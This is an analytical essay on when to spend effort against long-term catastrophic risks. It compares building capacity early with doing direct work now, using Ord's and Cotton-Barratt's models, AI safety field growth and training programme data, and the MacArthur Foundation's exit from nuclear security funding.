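# Leverage and waste in early action on long-term catastrophic risks

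## What counts as early action, leverage and waste

Early action on a long-term catastrophic risk is work that people do years or decades before a danger could strike, to prevent it or limit the damage. People have done such work on pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced AI. They have to decide when to act, because time or money spent now can't be spent later, and people know least about a danger while it is still far away.

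A hypothetical funder in year 0 faces a danger that may arrive in year 5 or in year 40, and nobody can tell her which. She can pay for a study of it, train students, press for a law, or save the money. Five years is long enough for a study and perhaps for a law, but students who start a degree in year 0 will barely have finished. If the danger arrives in year 40, those students may hold senior positions, while the study may be out of date. Her savings will have grown, but they will be of little use if she has only a few weeks left to spend them.

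Such a wide range of dates is realistic. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that there is too little evidence to say precisely when AI will begin to transform the world, and that people should take that uncertainty into account when they plan.

### Dangers, and kinds of work against them

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would do severe harm on a global scale. Existential risk is narrower, covering only the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The US Congress wrote similar definitions into the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), but its definition of existential risk covers only extinction. Congress's examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and threats from emerging technologies.

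"Catastrophic" can also describe harm far below a global scale. Under California's SB 53, a law on AI developers, a risk is catastrophic if an AI model could materially contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation).

Direct work is research or policy aimed at one specific danger. Research into how to give an AI system human values may matter a great deal if AI is the danger, but it wouldn't help with a volcanic eruption. SB 53 is a policy example, since it requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Capacity building adds people, skills, money, institutions or influence that can later serve several purposes. Education is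 usually capacity building. Someone with a degree in epidemiology can work on whichever pathogen emerges, and could also use their statistical training in another field.

Some actions are harder to classify. In 2022 Congress also ordered the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report to Congress every ten years. The policy scholar Roger Pielke reports in *Global Existential Risks* that the department has since published the first one. A policy prompted this research, which covers many dangers at once. It fits best under course setting, which is work to find out which problems and methods deserve effort, and to redirect effort to them.

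Leverage is how much one more unit of effort changes the outcome, compared with the same unit spent at another time or on another task. A funder therefore needs to know whether a study in year 0 would do more good than the same study in year 20, or than ten scholarships now, not just whether it would do some good. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short overview on a discussion site for effective altruists, lists considerations on both sides. People can aim better at near dangers, and only those alive now can act on them. However, later dangers might be larger, and building capacity today might increase the total effort against them.

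Waste is effort that could have been put to better use, judging by the evidence available at the time. A grant can do some good and still be partly wasteful if the funder had a plainly better option. The fact that a danger never arrived does not by itself show that effort to prevent it was wasted.

### The logarithmic rule

Much of the argument about leverage depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each added unit of effort achieves less than the one before. How quickly returns diminish depends on the problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a rule for problems so unfamiliar that nobody knows their difficulty even to within a factor of ten. He meant one-off problems, mainly research questions, though he thought political lobbying for a large change might also qualify.

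His model assumes, as a simplification, that a problem has a fixed difficulty: it is completely solved once total effort reaches that level, and no part of it is solved before then. The funder doesn't know the level. Suppose it could lie anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000 units of effort, where a unit might be one researcher working for one year. Suppose also that the level is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold intervals in that range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), so each has a one-in-six chance of containing it.

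After 10 units, then, the chance of having solved the problem is one in six, or about 17%. After 1,000 units it is three in six, or 50%. In general, if *a* is the lowest plausible difficulty, *b* the highest and *x* the total effort, and *x* lies between them,

chance of success by *x* = ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

The chance therefore rises with the logarithm of effort. The value of the next unit of effort is the slope of that curve, 1/(*x* · ln(*b*/*a*)). Since *a* and *b* are fixed, this value is proportional to 1/*x*.

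In the example, an extra unit at *x* = 10 adds about 0.72 percentage points to the chance of success. At *x* = 1,000 it adds about 0.0072 points, a hundredth as much. Every doubling of effort adds the same five points, but doubling takes ten more units at *x* = 10 and a thousand more at *x* = 1,000.

These are the odds before anyone starts. If the workers have already put in *x* units and would have recognised a solution, they have learned that the problem is harder than *x*, and Cotton-Barratt's formula changes to 1/(*x* · ln(*b*/*x*)). With the same numbers, the next unit has about a 0.87% chance of success after 10 failed units and about a 0.014% chance after 1,000. The gap shrinks from a factor of 100 to a factor of 60, so the 1/*x* term still has a much larger effect than the logarithm.

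Cotton-Barratt suggests a rough test for when to use this rule: there should be no level of difficulty *X* for which one would put more than a 30% chance on the true difficulty lying between *X* and 10*X*. The example passes, with a 17% chance for each power of ten. A vaccination campaign would fail because, even if discovering the vaccine were cheap, making and delivering billions of doses would have a minimum cost, and below that minimum extra money would achieve almost nothing. The rule also doesn't fit tasks that repeat a known activity many times. The hundredth scholarship probably costs about as much as the tenth, so the rule suits the funder's study and law better than her scholarships.

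There is some evidence that whole fields behave in a similar way. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt concedes that other causes may be involved. Cotton-Barratt's theoretical explanation is that a field contains many problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, and people tend to finish the easy ones first.

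The logarithmic model fits worst at the start of a field, where much early action takes place. Roland Wagner-Döbler, whose work Cotton-Barratt cites, found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. Under a square root, the value of the next unit falls tenfold between *x* = 10 and *x* = 1,000, instead of a hundredfold. This is thin evidence, because the number of contributors is an uncertain measure of progress, but it is a reason to treat 1/*x* as a first guess.

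The *x* that matters to the funder is the total effort anyone will have put in by the time the danger arrives, including work not yet done. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues for early direct work on the grounds that this total is likely to be far smaller for a danger that comes soon.

### Five ways to lose effort

Diminishing returns make effort less valuable even when everyone chooses well. Effort can also go to the wrong problem. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group to which Cotton-Barratt also belonged, Ord gives the example of someone who believes that AI is the largest existential risk and spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. It may later turn out that another danger mattered more. This risk is high for the funder's study but much lower for her students, who can change subjects.

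Early action can address the right danger with the wrong method. Suppose AI was the right danger, but rules for AI research would have helped more than technical work. This kind of mistake can be hard to recognise even while the work is going on. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches without knowing which of them are any good. A failure might mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. The best strategy in the model alternates between trying new approaches and going back to old ones. A funder whose first study finds nothing therefore does not yet know whether she backed the wrong method.

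Ord's researcher may also find that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. This loss is usually partial. Cotton-Barratt points out that if one person does not solve a problem, someone else typically solves it later. Suppose others spend $10 million a year on a question and a funder adds $1 million. If the others would have found the answer anyway, the funder has brought it forward by about a tenth of a year, or five weeks. Getting a malaria vaccine five weeks sooner can save a great many lives, but if a danger has a fixed arrival date, the five weeks help only if that date falls within them. The funder's money does free some of the others' money for other uses, which recovers part of the value. Early work can also lose value because later researchers with better tools might have done in a month what took an early researcher a year.

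Some work is good when finished but loses value before anyone needs it. For example, trained people leave for other jobs, or the technology a study describes changes. Ord counts a gain in skill or influence as lasting only if it needs little upkeep. California's legislators seem to have considered this problem too. SB 53 applies to AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold may not identify the most advanced models for long, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

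Finally, early work can do harm. Ord warns that a movement which grows too fast may lose its core values or become more likely to collapse. Cotton-Barratt worries that if many people work on the assumption that AI is coming soon, and it doesn't come, the public may pay less attention when the danger is real. He thinks people could guard against this.

### Unused insurance

Unused insurance is preparation that was sensible when made, for a danger that then did not come. It is different from all five of these losses because it isn't wasted, just as a homeowner's premiums aren't wasted if her house never burns down.

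Suppose the funder puts the chance that the danger arrives in year 5 at one in ten, and suppose $1 million of preparation now would prevent $50 million of harm if it did. On average, she prevents $5 million of harm for each $1 million she spends, but nine times out of ten she prevents none. Anyone who judged her only by the result would call her a bad planner in those nine cases and credit her with foresight in the tenth, although her decision was the same in all ten.

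Hindsight makes this worse because it also changes how likely the danger seems to have been. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of someone who reasonably thinks AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon. If it doesn't, people will usually look back with better knowledge and conclude that the chance was far below 1%, perhaps zero. The preparation then looks foolish as well as unnecessary. He suspects that fear of this puts people off such work, since few want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a mistake.

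The absence of a catastrophe can also have several explanations: the danger was never coming, preparation stopped it, or the preparation was useless and everyone was lucky. Distinguishing between them requires asking how likely the danger looked at the time and whether the preparation would have worked if it had come. A pandemic plan that would have failed in a pandemic was wasted effort even if no pandemic occurred.

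Work on the wrong problem is the hardest case to distinguish from unused insurance. Ord accepts that nobody could blame the researcher in his example for failing to foresee the future, but he does blame her for leaving herself "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck", because she knew how little she could foresee and could have done the work later. On this view, her own ignorance was part of the evidence, and ignoring it was a kind of waste. Someone who thinks the danger might have come early would answer that waiting could have made the work too late, and would call her decade of work insurance.

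People who accept all these definitions still give the funder four different answers. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord favours first building up people, institutions and a better sense of direction, and leaving most direct work until the danger is closer. Cotton-Barratt argues for more direct work now, in case the danger arrives early. A third answer is to wait until the danger is clear enough for people to see what would help. The fourth is to invest the money so there is more to spend when better opportunities appear.

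## The case for building people and institutions first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord expected work on existential risk to continue for decades and considered which kinds should come first. He recommended putting more effort into course setting and capacity building over the following ten years, and doing direct work on specific dangers mainly in the decades after that.

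### Ord's argument

He argues for delaying direct work because people are nearsighted about the future. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Someone working when the danger is near can see it more clearly and choose her work accordingly. If this were the only consideration, an hour of work would be worth more the later it was done.

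But some early work, such as course setting, improves the work that follows it. Ord imagines effective altruists training many specialists for one danger when they should be training people who can move between dangers. Noticing the mistake after two years rather than twenty would prevent eighteen years of misdirected training.

The essay divides capacity building into self-improvement and growth. Self-improvement is a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management or political influence. Organisations can also improve themselves by becoming more efficient or less likely to collapse. People can use these gains for longer if they make them earlier.

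Growth increases how much work people can do later. Investing money is a simple example, but Ord expected more from movement building, which means persuading others to give some of their time or money to the cause. He thought a movement could grow by more than 10% a year until it had reached the people who were easiest to reach, and that one early hour of movement building might produce a hundred hours of work later. He suggested treating growth that soon levels off as self-improvement. For example, an organisation that goes from raising $10,000 a year to $1,000,000 a year, and stays there, has made a single large gain.

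Ord also gave serial depth, the number of steps that people must do one after another, as a reason to start some direct work early. If a research problem has ten such steps and each takes two years, it will take twenty years however many researchers join. Ord was less sure of this effect than of any other. He didn't know how far ahead such research had to begin, and the examples he knew from business spanned a couple of years at most.

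He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done now would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thought it equally plausible that work on growth or on a better direction would produce ten times as much value. He doesn't give the baseline for the second figure, but if he was comparing both with an hour of direct work done later, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of technical research that year.

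Ord measured neither figure, but working on the wrong danger, using the wrong method, duplicating work and lacking later tools could together account for the first. If each of these four problems halves the expected value, one-sixteenth is left. If each removes only a fifth, about 41% is left. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how bad one thinks each problem is, and it will differ from one piece of research to another.

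The case also depends on a long wait. In his 2014 essay, Ord cited a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among respondents from a list of the top 100 AI researchers, it was 2050. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said that artificial general intelligence could still easily be more than a decade off, but ten years would leave much less time for growth than thirty. The essay allows for this, since Ord expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from movement building and course setting, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

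He also allowed for some early direct work, which he valued for its effect on later work. People might need to study a danger to learn whether it is credible, or which parts of it deserve attention. Early research could give a subject enough academic standing to attract many mainstream researchers. It could also help raise money and keep a movement together, because people lose interest in a cause that stays abstract for too long.

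An EA Forum commenter on the Global Priorities Project essay thought this undersold direct work. The commenter argued that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do it too, while only talking about research attracts people who like to talk. People also learn things from research that they couldn't learn from planning, the commenter said, and somebody has to do it eventually. The commenter added that a gifted AI researcher should probably do AI research, whatever the general rule about timing. That seems right, and Ord's essay allows for it, because he compares typical hours of work rather than giving everyone the same advice.

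### How much growth is worth

Suppose a group has one unit of capacity today, which might be a hundred trained people, and grows by a fraction *g* each year. After *n* years it has (1 + *g*)^*n* units. Suppose also that each year it has a chance *p* of collapsing and losing everything. Its expected capacity is then ((1 + *g*)(1 − *p*))^*n*. In the table, *n* is 15 years and *p* is 3%.

| Yearly growth | Capacity after 15 years | With a 3% yearly chance of collapse | If growth stops after year 5 | If growth stops after year 5, with the same chance of collapse |
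|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 15.4 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 28.4 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

A group with a 3% yearly risk of collapse has only a 63% chance of surviving 15 years. An early end to growth does more damage. Five years of 25% growth produce less than fifteen years of 10% growth. If a group grows by 10% a year for five years and then stops growing, the same 3% risk leaves its expected size ten years later about the same as at the start.

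Ord's tenfold estimate is about what 20% annual growth gives after 15 years, allowing for the risk of collapse. Getting his hundredfold return on an hour of work from compound growth alone would take 20% a year for 25 years, or 10% a year for 48. So the most optimistic figure in the essay requires fast growth for nearly the whole wait he assumed.

The reduction in danger also grows more slowly than the number of people working on it. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, with a difficulty anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000 units, multiplying total effort by 15.4 raises the chance of success by about 20 percentage points, and multiplying it by 2.5 raises it by about 7. Six times as many people therefore produce about three times the improvement, which still favours growth, but by less than the difference in headcount.

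The table also treats a collapse as a total loss. In practice, people keep much of what they know when an organisation closes, though they may use it elsewhere. Finished research also survives a collapse, which is a point in favour of direct work.

### When a degree pays off

The value of self-improvement depends on how far away the danger is. Suppose a degree takes four years and makes a person 50% more productive. If the danger is *T* years away, she can do *T* years of work without the degree, or the equivalent of 1.5 × (*T* − 4) years with it. The two are equal when *T* is 12, so the degree lets her do more work only if the danger is more than twelve years away. If the degree doubles her productivity, the threshold is eight years.

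The funder from the earlier example, whose danger may arrive in year 5 or year 40, can make the same comparison. If the danger comes in year 5, a student who takes the degree does the equivalent of 1.5 years of work instead of 5. If it comes in year 40, she does the equivalent of 54 years instead of 40. If the two dates are equally likely, she averages about 28 years of work with the degree and 22.5 without it. Nearsightedness strengthens the case for the degree, because the graduate does more of her work when people can see the danger clearly.

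Nearsightedness also affects the choice of training. Ord thought that general-purpose resources such as money and political influence were especially resistant to it, because people can redirect them to whatever turns out to matter. Narrow technical skills are harder to redirect. In late 2025 MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees expected organisations to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, because AI would do more of it. They expected more demand for people who could judge which research was worth doing. For governance jobs, they most wanted people who knew AI policy and had worked in government. A funder who had paid for several years of routine coding practice could therefore have trained people for jobs that were expected to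 become scarcer.

### The growth of AI safety

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on the systems themselves and non-technical work on policy, governance and advocacy. The field is a good test of Ord's advice because many of its funders and organisers tried to build up people early.

Advocates of building the AI safety field first got the growth they wanted. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time workers. The same analyst counted 300 and 100 in 2022, so the total grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40% a year. The analyst estimates that since 2010 the technical staff has grown by 21% a year and the non-technical staff by about 30%. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022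 to more than 300 in 2025, although some of them may have relabeled work they were already doing.

These counts are rough. The analyst assumed that each organisation had always had as many staff as it has now, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety workers appear in the figures for 2010, the year it was founded. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 researchers then, not the roughly 50 in the count, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high. If 30 is right, the technical side grew about twentyfold in ten years, or 35% a year. Another reader pointed out that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suspected that the present count was also much too low.

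There is plenty of money for capacity building. The capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a member of the team. The team now works mostly on AI, and its 11 staff are about a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers. The staff member joined in 2021, dividing their time between technical grants and capacity building, and moved to capacity building full time because it seemed several times more effective, perhaps ten times. That is close to Ord's estimate, but the staff member chose this work and now wants others to join it. They also think that opportunities for technical grants have improved a good deal since 2021, as Ord's schedule would predict.

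The field's growth alone doesn't show how much early capacity building contributed to it. The number of technical staff began to rise quickly around 2020, and the number of non-technical staff began to grow faster around 2023. AI systems were improving fast in those years, and many people may have joined because of what they saw the systems do.

The research that creates the danger was growing too. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated from other figures that the number of researchers making AI more capable was rising by 30% to 40% a year. At 35% a year, that group would be 4.5 times as large after five years, while technical safety staff, growing at 21%, would be 2.6 times as large. If safety workers have to check what capability researchers build, the safety field could fall behind even while growing.

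### What training programmes report

Showing that capacity building caused the growth requires knowing what its graduates would have done without it. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes for such evidence. The field has spent at least $70 million on training programmes. None of the 17 had published data on a comparison group, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims about alumni, and none had set its measures of success before a group of trainees started.

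Some training programs report impressive results. LASR Labs, which trains technical researchers, says in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and has raised $35 million, says 25% of its graduates reach "impactful roles" within six months. But Thomas-Walters found that BlueDot had not defined an impactful role or said how many graduates it had counted.

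MATS publishes more outcome data than most programmes, but such data are hard to interpret. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 123 people replied. The results table shows at least 83% of respondents from each cohort working at an AI safety organisation, but the written summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. Several cohorts had ten respondents or fewer. People with good news are also more likely to answer, and MATS treats the results as an upper limit on its effect.

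*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports a larger survey from 2023, in which the Coefficient Giving team asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers. 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding among their top four influences. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Respondents had no list to choose from, which makes their answers more convincing. However, they knew who was asking, and the team got some of their names from the organisations the survey was meant to assess. The team also chose people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so the survey can't show how many others went through the same programmes and left.

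Thomas-Walters sets a stricter test. A placement adds to a field only if the graduate would not otherwise have entered it and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. Some MATS placements may not meet the first condition, since 30% of the programme's alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way in. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on the second condition. In the MATS survey, 30 people said the programme had strengthened their résumé and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. Both help a candidate to beat other candidates but may add little to the field. Another 32 said it had improved their skills, which is a clearer gain for the field.

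Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the fellowship exists mainly to get talented people into AI safety faster. In an earlier survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Some effects may be much larger. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, the organisation he founded to test AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS. One organisation like that could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, and an average placement rate would not reveal its effect.

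Programmes could gather better evidence cheaply because they already score their applicants. They could compare applicants they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected, who are probably about as able. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second worked in AI safety eighteen months later, the programme probably raised the rate by about 20 percentage points for people near the cut-off. Most cohorts are too small for this, so Thomas-Walters suggests that programmes pool their data. Someone who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, objected that its organisers run it mainly for the best three of fifteen participants, whom this comparison would leave out. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are fair, but the study would still be worth doing.

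Another commenter had proposed going further by choosing among the best applicants by lottery. Kidd objected that artificial general intelligence was probably only a few years away, so MATS couldn't accept a weaker cohort. That may be a good reason to avoid a lottery, but it doesn't apply to a study of past applicants. Such a short timeline also weakens the case for growth, because growing 20% a year adds only 44% in two years. If Kidd is right about the date, the case for MATS has to rest on what its fellows do soon after they finish.

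### Newcomers and mentors

AI safety's recent expansion fits Ord's worry that rapid growth could change a movement's values. If the counts for 2022 and 2025 are comparable, at least 64% of the people working in AI safety in 2025 had arrived in the previous three years, so newcomers outnumbered the people who might have passed on the field's aims and standards. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* notes that many more people came to the field through effective altruism before 2023, while newer recruits more often come to it directly. A funder could therefore no longer assume that recruits would share her priorities. This doesn't show that the field's values have got worse, and a wider range of people may bring knowledge that it lacked.

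A shortage of mentors is a more immediate limit. The people MATS interviewed described many talented juniors and too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many people well, so organisations hire those who need little help. Yet training programmes continue to produce juniors in large numbers. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the entire 2025 count. Some will take more than one fellowship, and some will find work the count missed, but many will probably not find a job in the field.

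This shortage supports Ord's view that some capacity has to start early, because training a mentor also has serial depth. Mentors have to learn the work and do it for years before they can teach it, so a large grant in 2026 can't produce one that year. The shortage is also a reason to spend less on recruiting beginners today. The same money might do more if it helped experienced researchers become good supervisors, or trained people for jobs outside research. One reader of *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* wanted more paid training for non-researchers, but admitted having no good idea what it should look like.

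Graduates may also join the work that creates the danger. Someone who learns how to make AI models safer learns much of what is needed to make them more powerful, and the companies that build the most advanced models employ people for both. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes one successful career that led through a student group at Harvard to alignment research at OpenAI, and another that led through a university group to Google DeepMind. The people who recruited them would probably call both a success, since both do safety research, but others might worry about who employs them. The MATS alumni survey doesn't show how common such moves are. Its table places most respondents both at AI safety organisations and at leading AI companies without defining either label, so it can't separate people who make models safer from people who make them more capable.

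Even safety research can have an uncertain effect. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit pointed out that people in the field seriously disagree about whether training models on human ratings of their answers has been good or bad for safety. A graduate could therefore do what her funder hoped and still, on some views, add to the danger.

### What happened when a nuclear funder left

AI safety has grown for most of its short history. Nuclear security is an older field, and its recent experience shows what can happen to trained people when a major funder leaves.

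The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, began funding work on international security in 1984, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. In early 2021 it announced that it would make a last round of nuclear grants and stop in 2023. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains that the programme had a time limit and that a review had concluded it would not meet its ambitious goals in time. The foundation committed $30 million to the last round.

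How much money the field lost depends on what one counts. Todd (2024), in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, says that MacArthur's withdrawal cut philanthropic funding by 40%, from $50 million to $30 million a year. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put the gap after 2023 at about $5 million a year, because she subtracted what new funders such as Longview Philanthropy were expected to give. MacArthur can't have caused the whole decline. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, quotes totals from a database of peace and security grants, in which nuclear funding fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020, before MacArthur announced its exit. Such totals can vary sharply from year to year if funders record a multi-year grant all at once, but they suggest that the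 field was already losing funding.

People in the field still felt the loss. *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, an Inside Philanthropy article, reported grantees' view that, of the several large programmes MacArthur was closing, nuclear security faced the most acute difficulties because it had so few other funders. Todd wrote that people with decades of experience would no longer be able to find jobs. An evaluation for the MacArthur Foundation found that grantees had achieved some notable successes, but that the foundation had ended the programme "at a sensitive moment".

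Some of the MacArthur Foundation's last nuclear grants went to capacity building. Its *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field* lists $2.7 million for four organisations to bring new and under-represented people into nuclear work. A training grant achieves much less if nobody pays the trainee's salary five years later, and the foundation was helping people enter the field just as it withdrew much of the money that might have employed them. It hoped other donors would step in, and some did.

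The nuclear case suggests that trained people need more ongoing support than Ord's idea of self-improvement implies. A specialist's knowledge may last, but the field can use it only while someone pays her. If she leaves after twenty years, a new funder can offer the same salary immediately, but it will take another twenty years for someone else to gain her experience. Toma argues that large grants over several years let organisations try new approaches in a way that small, restricted grants don't. Such grants also give experienced people a reason to stay.

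AI safety could suffer a similar shock. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team has funded MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours and many university groups, so one change of strategy could hurt them all at once. MATS says it could not run its upcoming programmes without Coefficient Giving and two other donors. This makes it worth spending money to reduce the risk of collapse, which Ord considered a particularly important kind of self-improvement. In the earlier calculation, a group that grows by 20% a year has an expected capacity of 9.8 after 15 years. If it cuts its yearly chance of collapse from 3% to 1%, its expected capacity rises to about 13, slightly more than if it grew by 22% a year instead. Finding a second major donor may therefore do a group as much good as recruiting faster.

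### When to stop recruiting

The argument for growth has no natural stopping point. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, compares doing a little direct work with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. Recruiting the friend nearly doubles one's lifetime impact. The staff member thinks that many people whom AI safety organisations now hire for technical or policy work would do more good by starting organisations that build capacity. But if recruiting is the better choice for the first person, it seems to be the better choice for the friend too, and for the friend's friend. If everyone followed this argument, nobody would do the direct work.

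Recruiting stops being worthwhile as the danger gets close. Suppose it takes someone a year to recruit an equally able colleague, who then needs two years of training. If the danger is ten years away, the recruiter gives up one year of direct work and gains seven years of her colleague's. If it is four years away, she gains only as much as she gave up. With less time than that, she would contribute more by doing the work herself.

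In practice, organisations may find it hard to stop. A training programme can count its fellows and their jobs every year, but it can't observe how much it has reduced the chance of a catastrophe, as Kidd pointed out in a comment on Thomas-Walters's audit. Its staff and donors will tend to judge it by what they can count, and by those measures another cohort always looks like progress. Ord's exceptions for early direct work help here, because a group that also does research will find out sooner whether the people it trains can do anything useful.

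The larger difficulty is that nobody knows when the last four years begin. A movement that plans to switch to direct work in year 30 will have done very little of it if the danger arrives in year 5. Ord later added a postscript to his essay crediting Cotton-Barratt with a major further reason for early direct work, as a hedge against the danger coming sooner than expected.

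## The case for direct work now as a hedge

Suppose ten researchers work on the funder's danger every year. They will have put in 50 researcher-years if the danger arrives in year 5, and 400 if it arrives in year 40. Under the logarithmic rule, the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to that total, so an extra researcher-year is worth eight times as much if the danger arrives in year 5. Direct work aimed at year 5 is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of an arrival in year 5 is above one in nine.

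The difference is larger if the number of researchers grows. At 10% growth a year, the total reaches about 61 researcher-years by year 5 and about 4,400 by year 40. One more researcher-year is worth about 72 times as much in the early case, and the break-even chance falls to about 1.4%.

Cotton-Barratt used this reasoning in 2015 to argue for some direct work straight away. He didn't reject Ord's case for building capacity first, but he added the simpler point that another catastrophe or unforeseen event may ruin long preparations before they produce results.

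### Comparing an early danger with a late one

His main example was AI. He compared two problems: *S*, making AI safe if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and *L*, making it safe if such AI arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He treated them separately because they may call for different work. With little time, researchers might have to guess what kind of AI system is coming and solve the problem only for that kind. With fifty years, they could look for a more general solution, or spend the first decades recruiting.

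The value *v* of a little extra work on either problem is the chance *p* that people will face it, multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. Under the logarithmic rule, that second chance is proportional to *n*/*r*. Here *r* is all the work that people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution, and *n* is how useful a unit of work is today compared with one done just before the danger arrives. Nearsightedness makes *n* smaller for distant dangers. Dividing the value for *S* by the value for *L* gives

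*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*).

The last ratio is the other way up because more total work makes each extra unit worth less.

For numbers, Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight estimates of the first ratio, made after a discussion, had a median of 0.22. If AI arrived within 70 years, in other words, there was about an 18% chance that it would arrive in the first 20. He had only five estimates of each of the other ratios, made without discussion, and their medians were 1.5 and 10. The result is

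0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

Extra direct work was therefore worth about three times as much on the early problem as on the late one, even though the late one was more than four times as likely.

The third ratio is easy to get wrong because nobody knows the totals. Suppose the total for the early problem is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000 researcher-years. The average is 5,050, but an extra researcher-year has the same expected value as it would if the total were known to be about 198. Most of that value comes from the case in which the total is only 100. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommended comparing the expected values of 1/*r*, not the expected totals.

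### If early work attracts more work

The calculation so far assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he built a second model in which work on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have already done. Someone who raises the total so far by 1% therefore also raises the total at every later date by 1%.

Under the logarithmic rule, every 1% increase, like every doubling, adds the same amount to the chance of success, so the arrival date no longer matters except through its probability. What matters is *h*, the work already done on each problem, because one new unit is a bigger share of a small total:

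*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*).

The median estimate was that the late problem had already received three times as much work as the early one. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so by this estimate work on the late problem is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that this model is biased towards the late problem because it assumes that growth never levels off. He expected the true figure to lie between those of the two models, so it could be above or below 1. He concluded that neither problem was several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other, and that the models weakly favoured more attention to the early one. He also thought that people working on the late problem should mainly try to attract others to it, which is close to Ord's advice.

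### How little the estimates settle

The individual estimates vary a great deal.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of facing each problem, *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Usefulness of present work, *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

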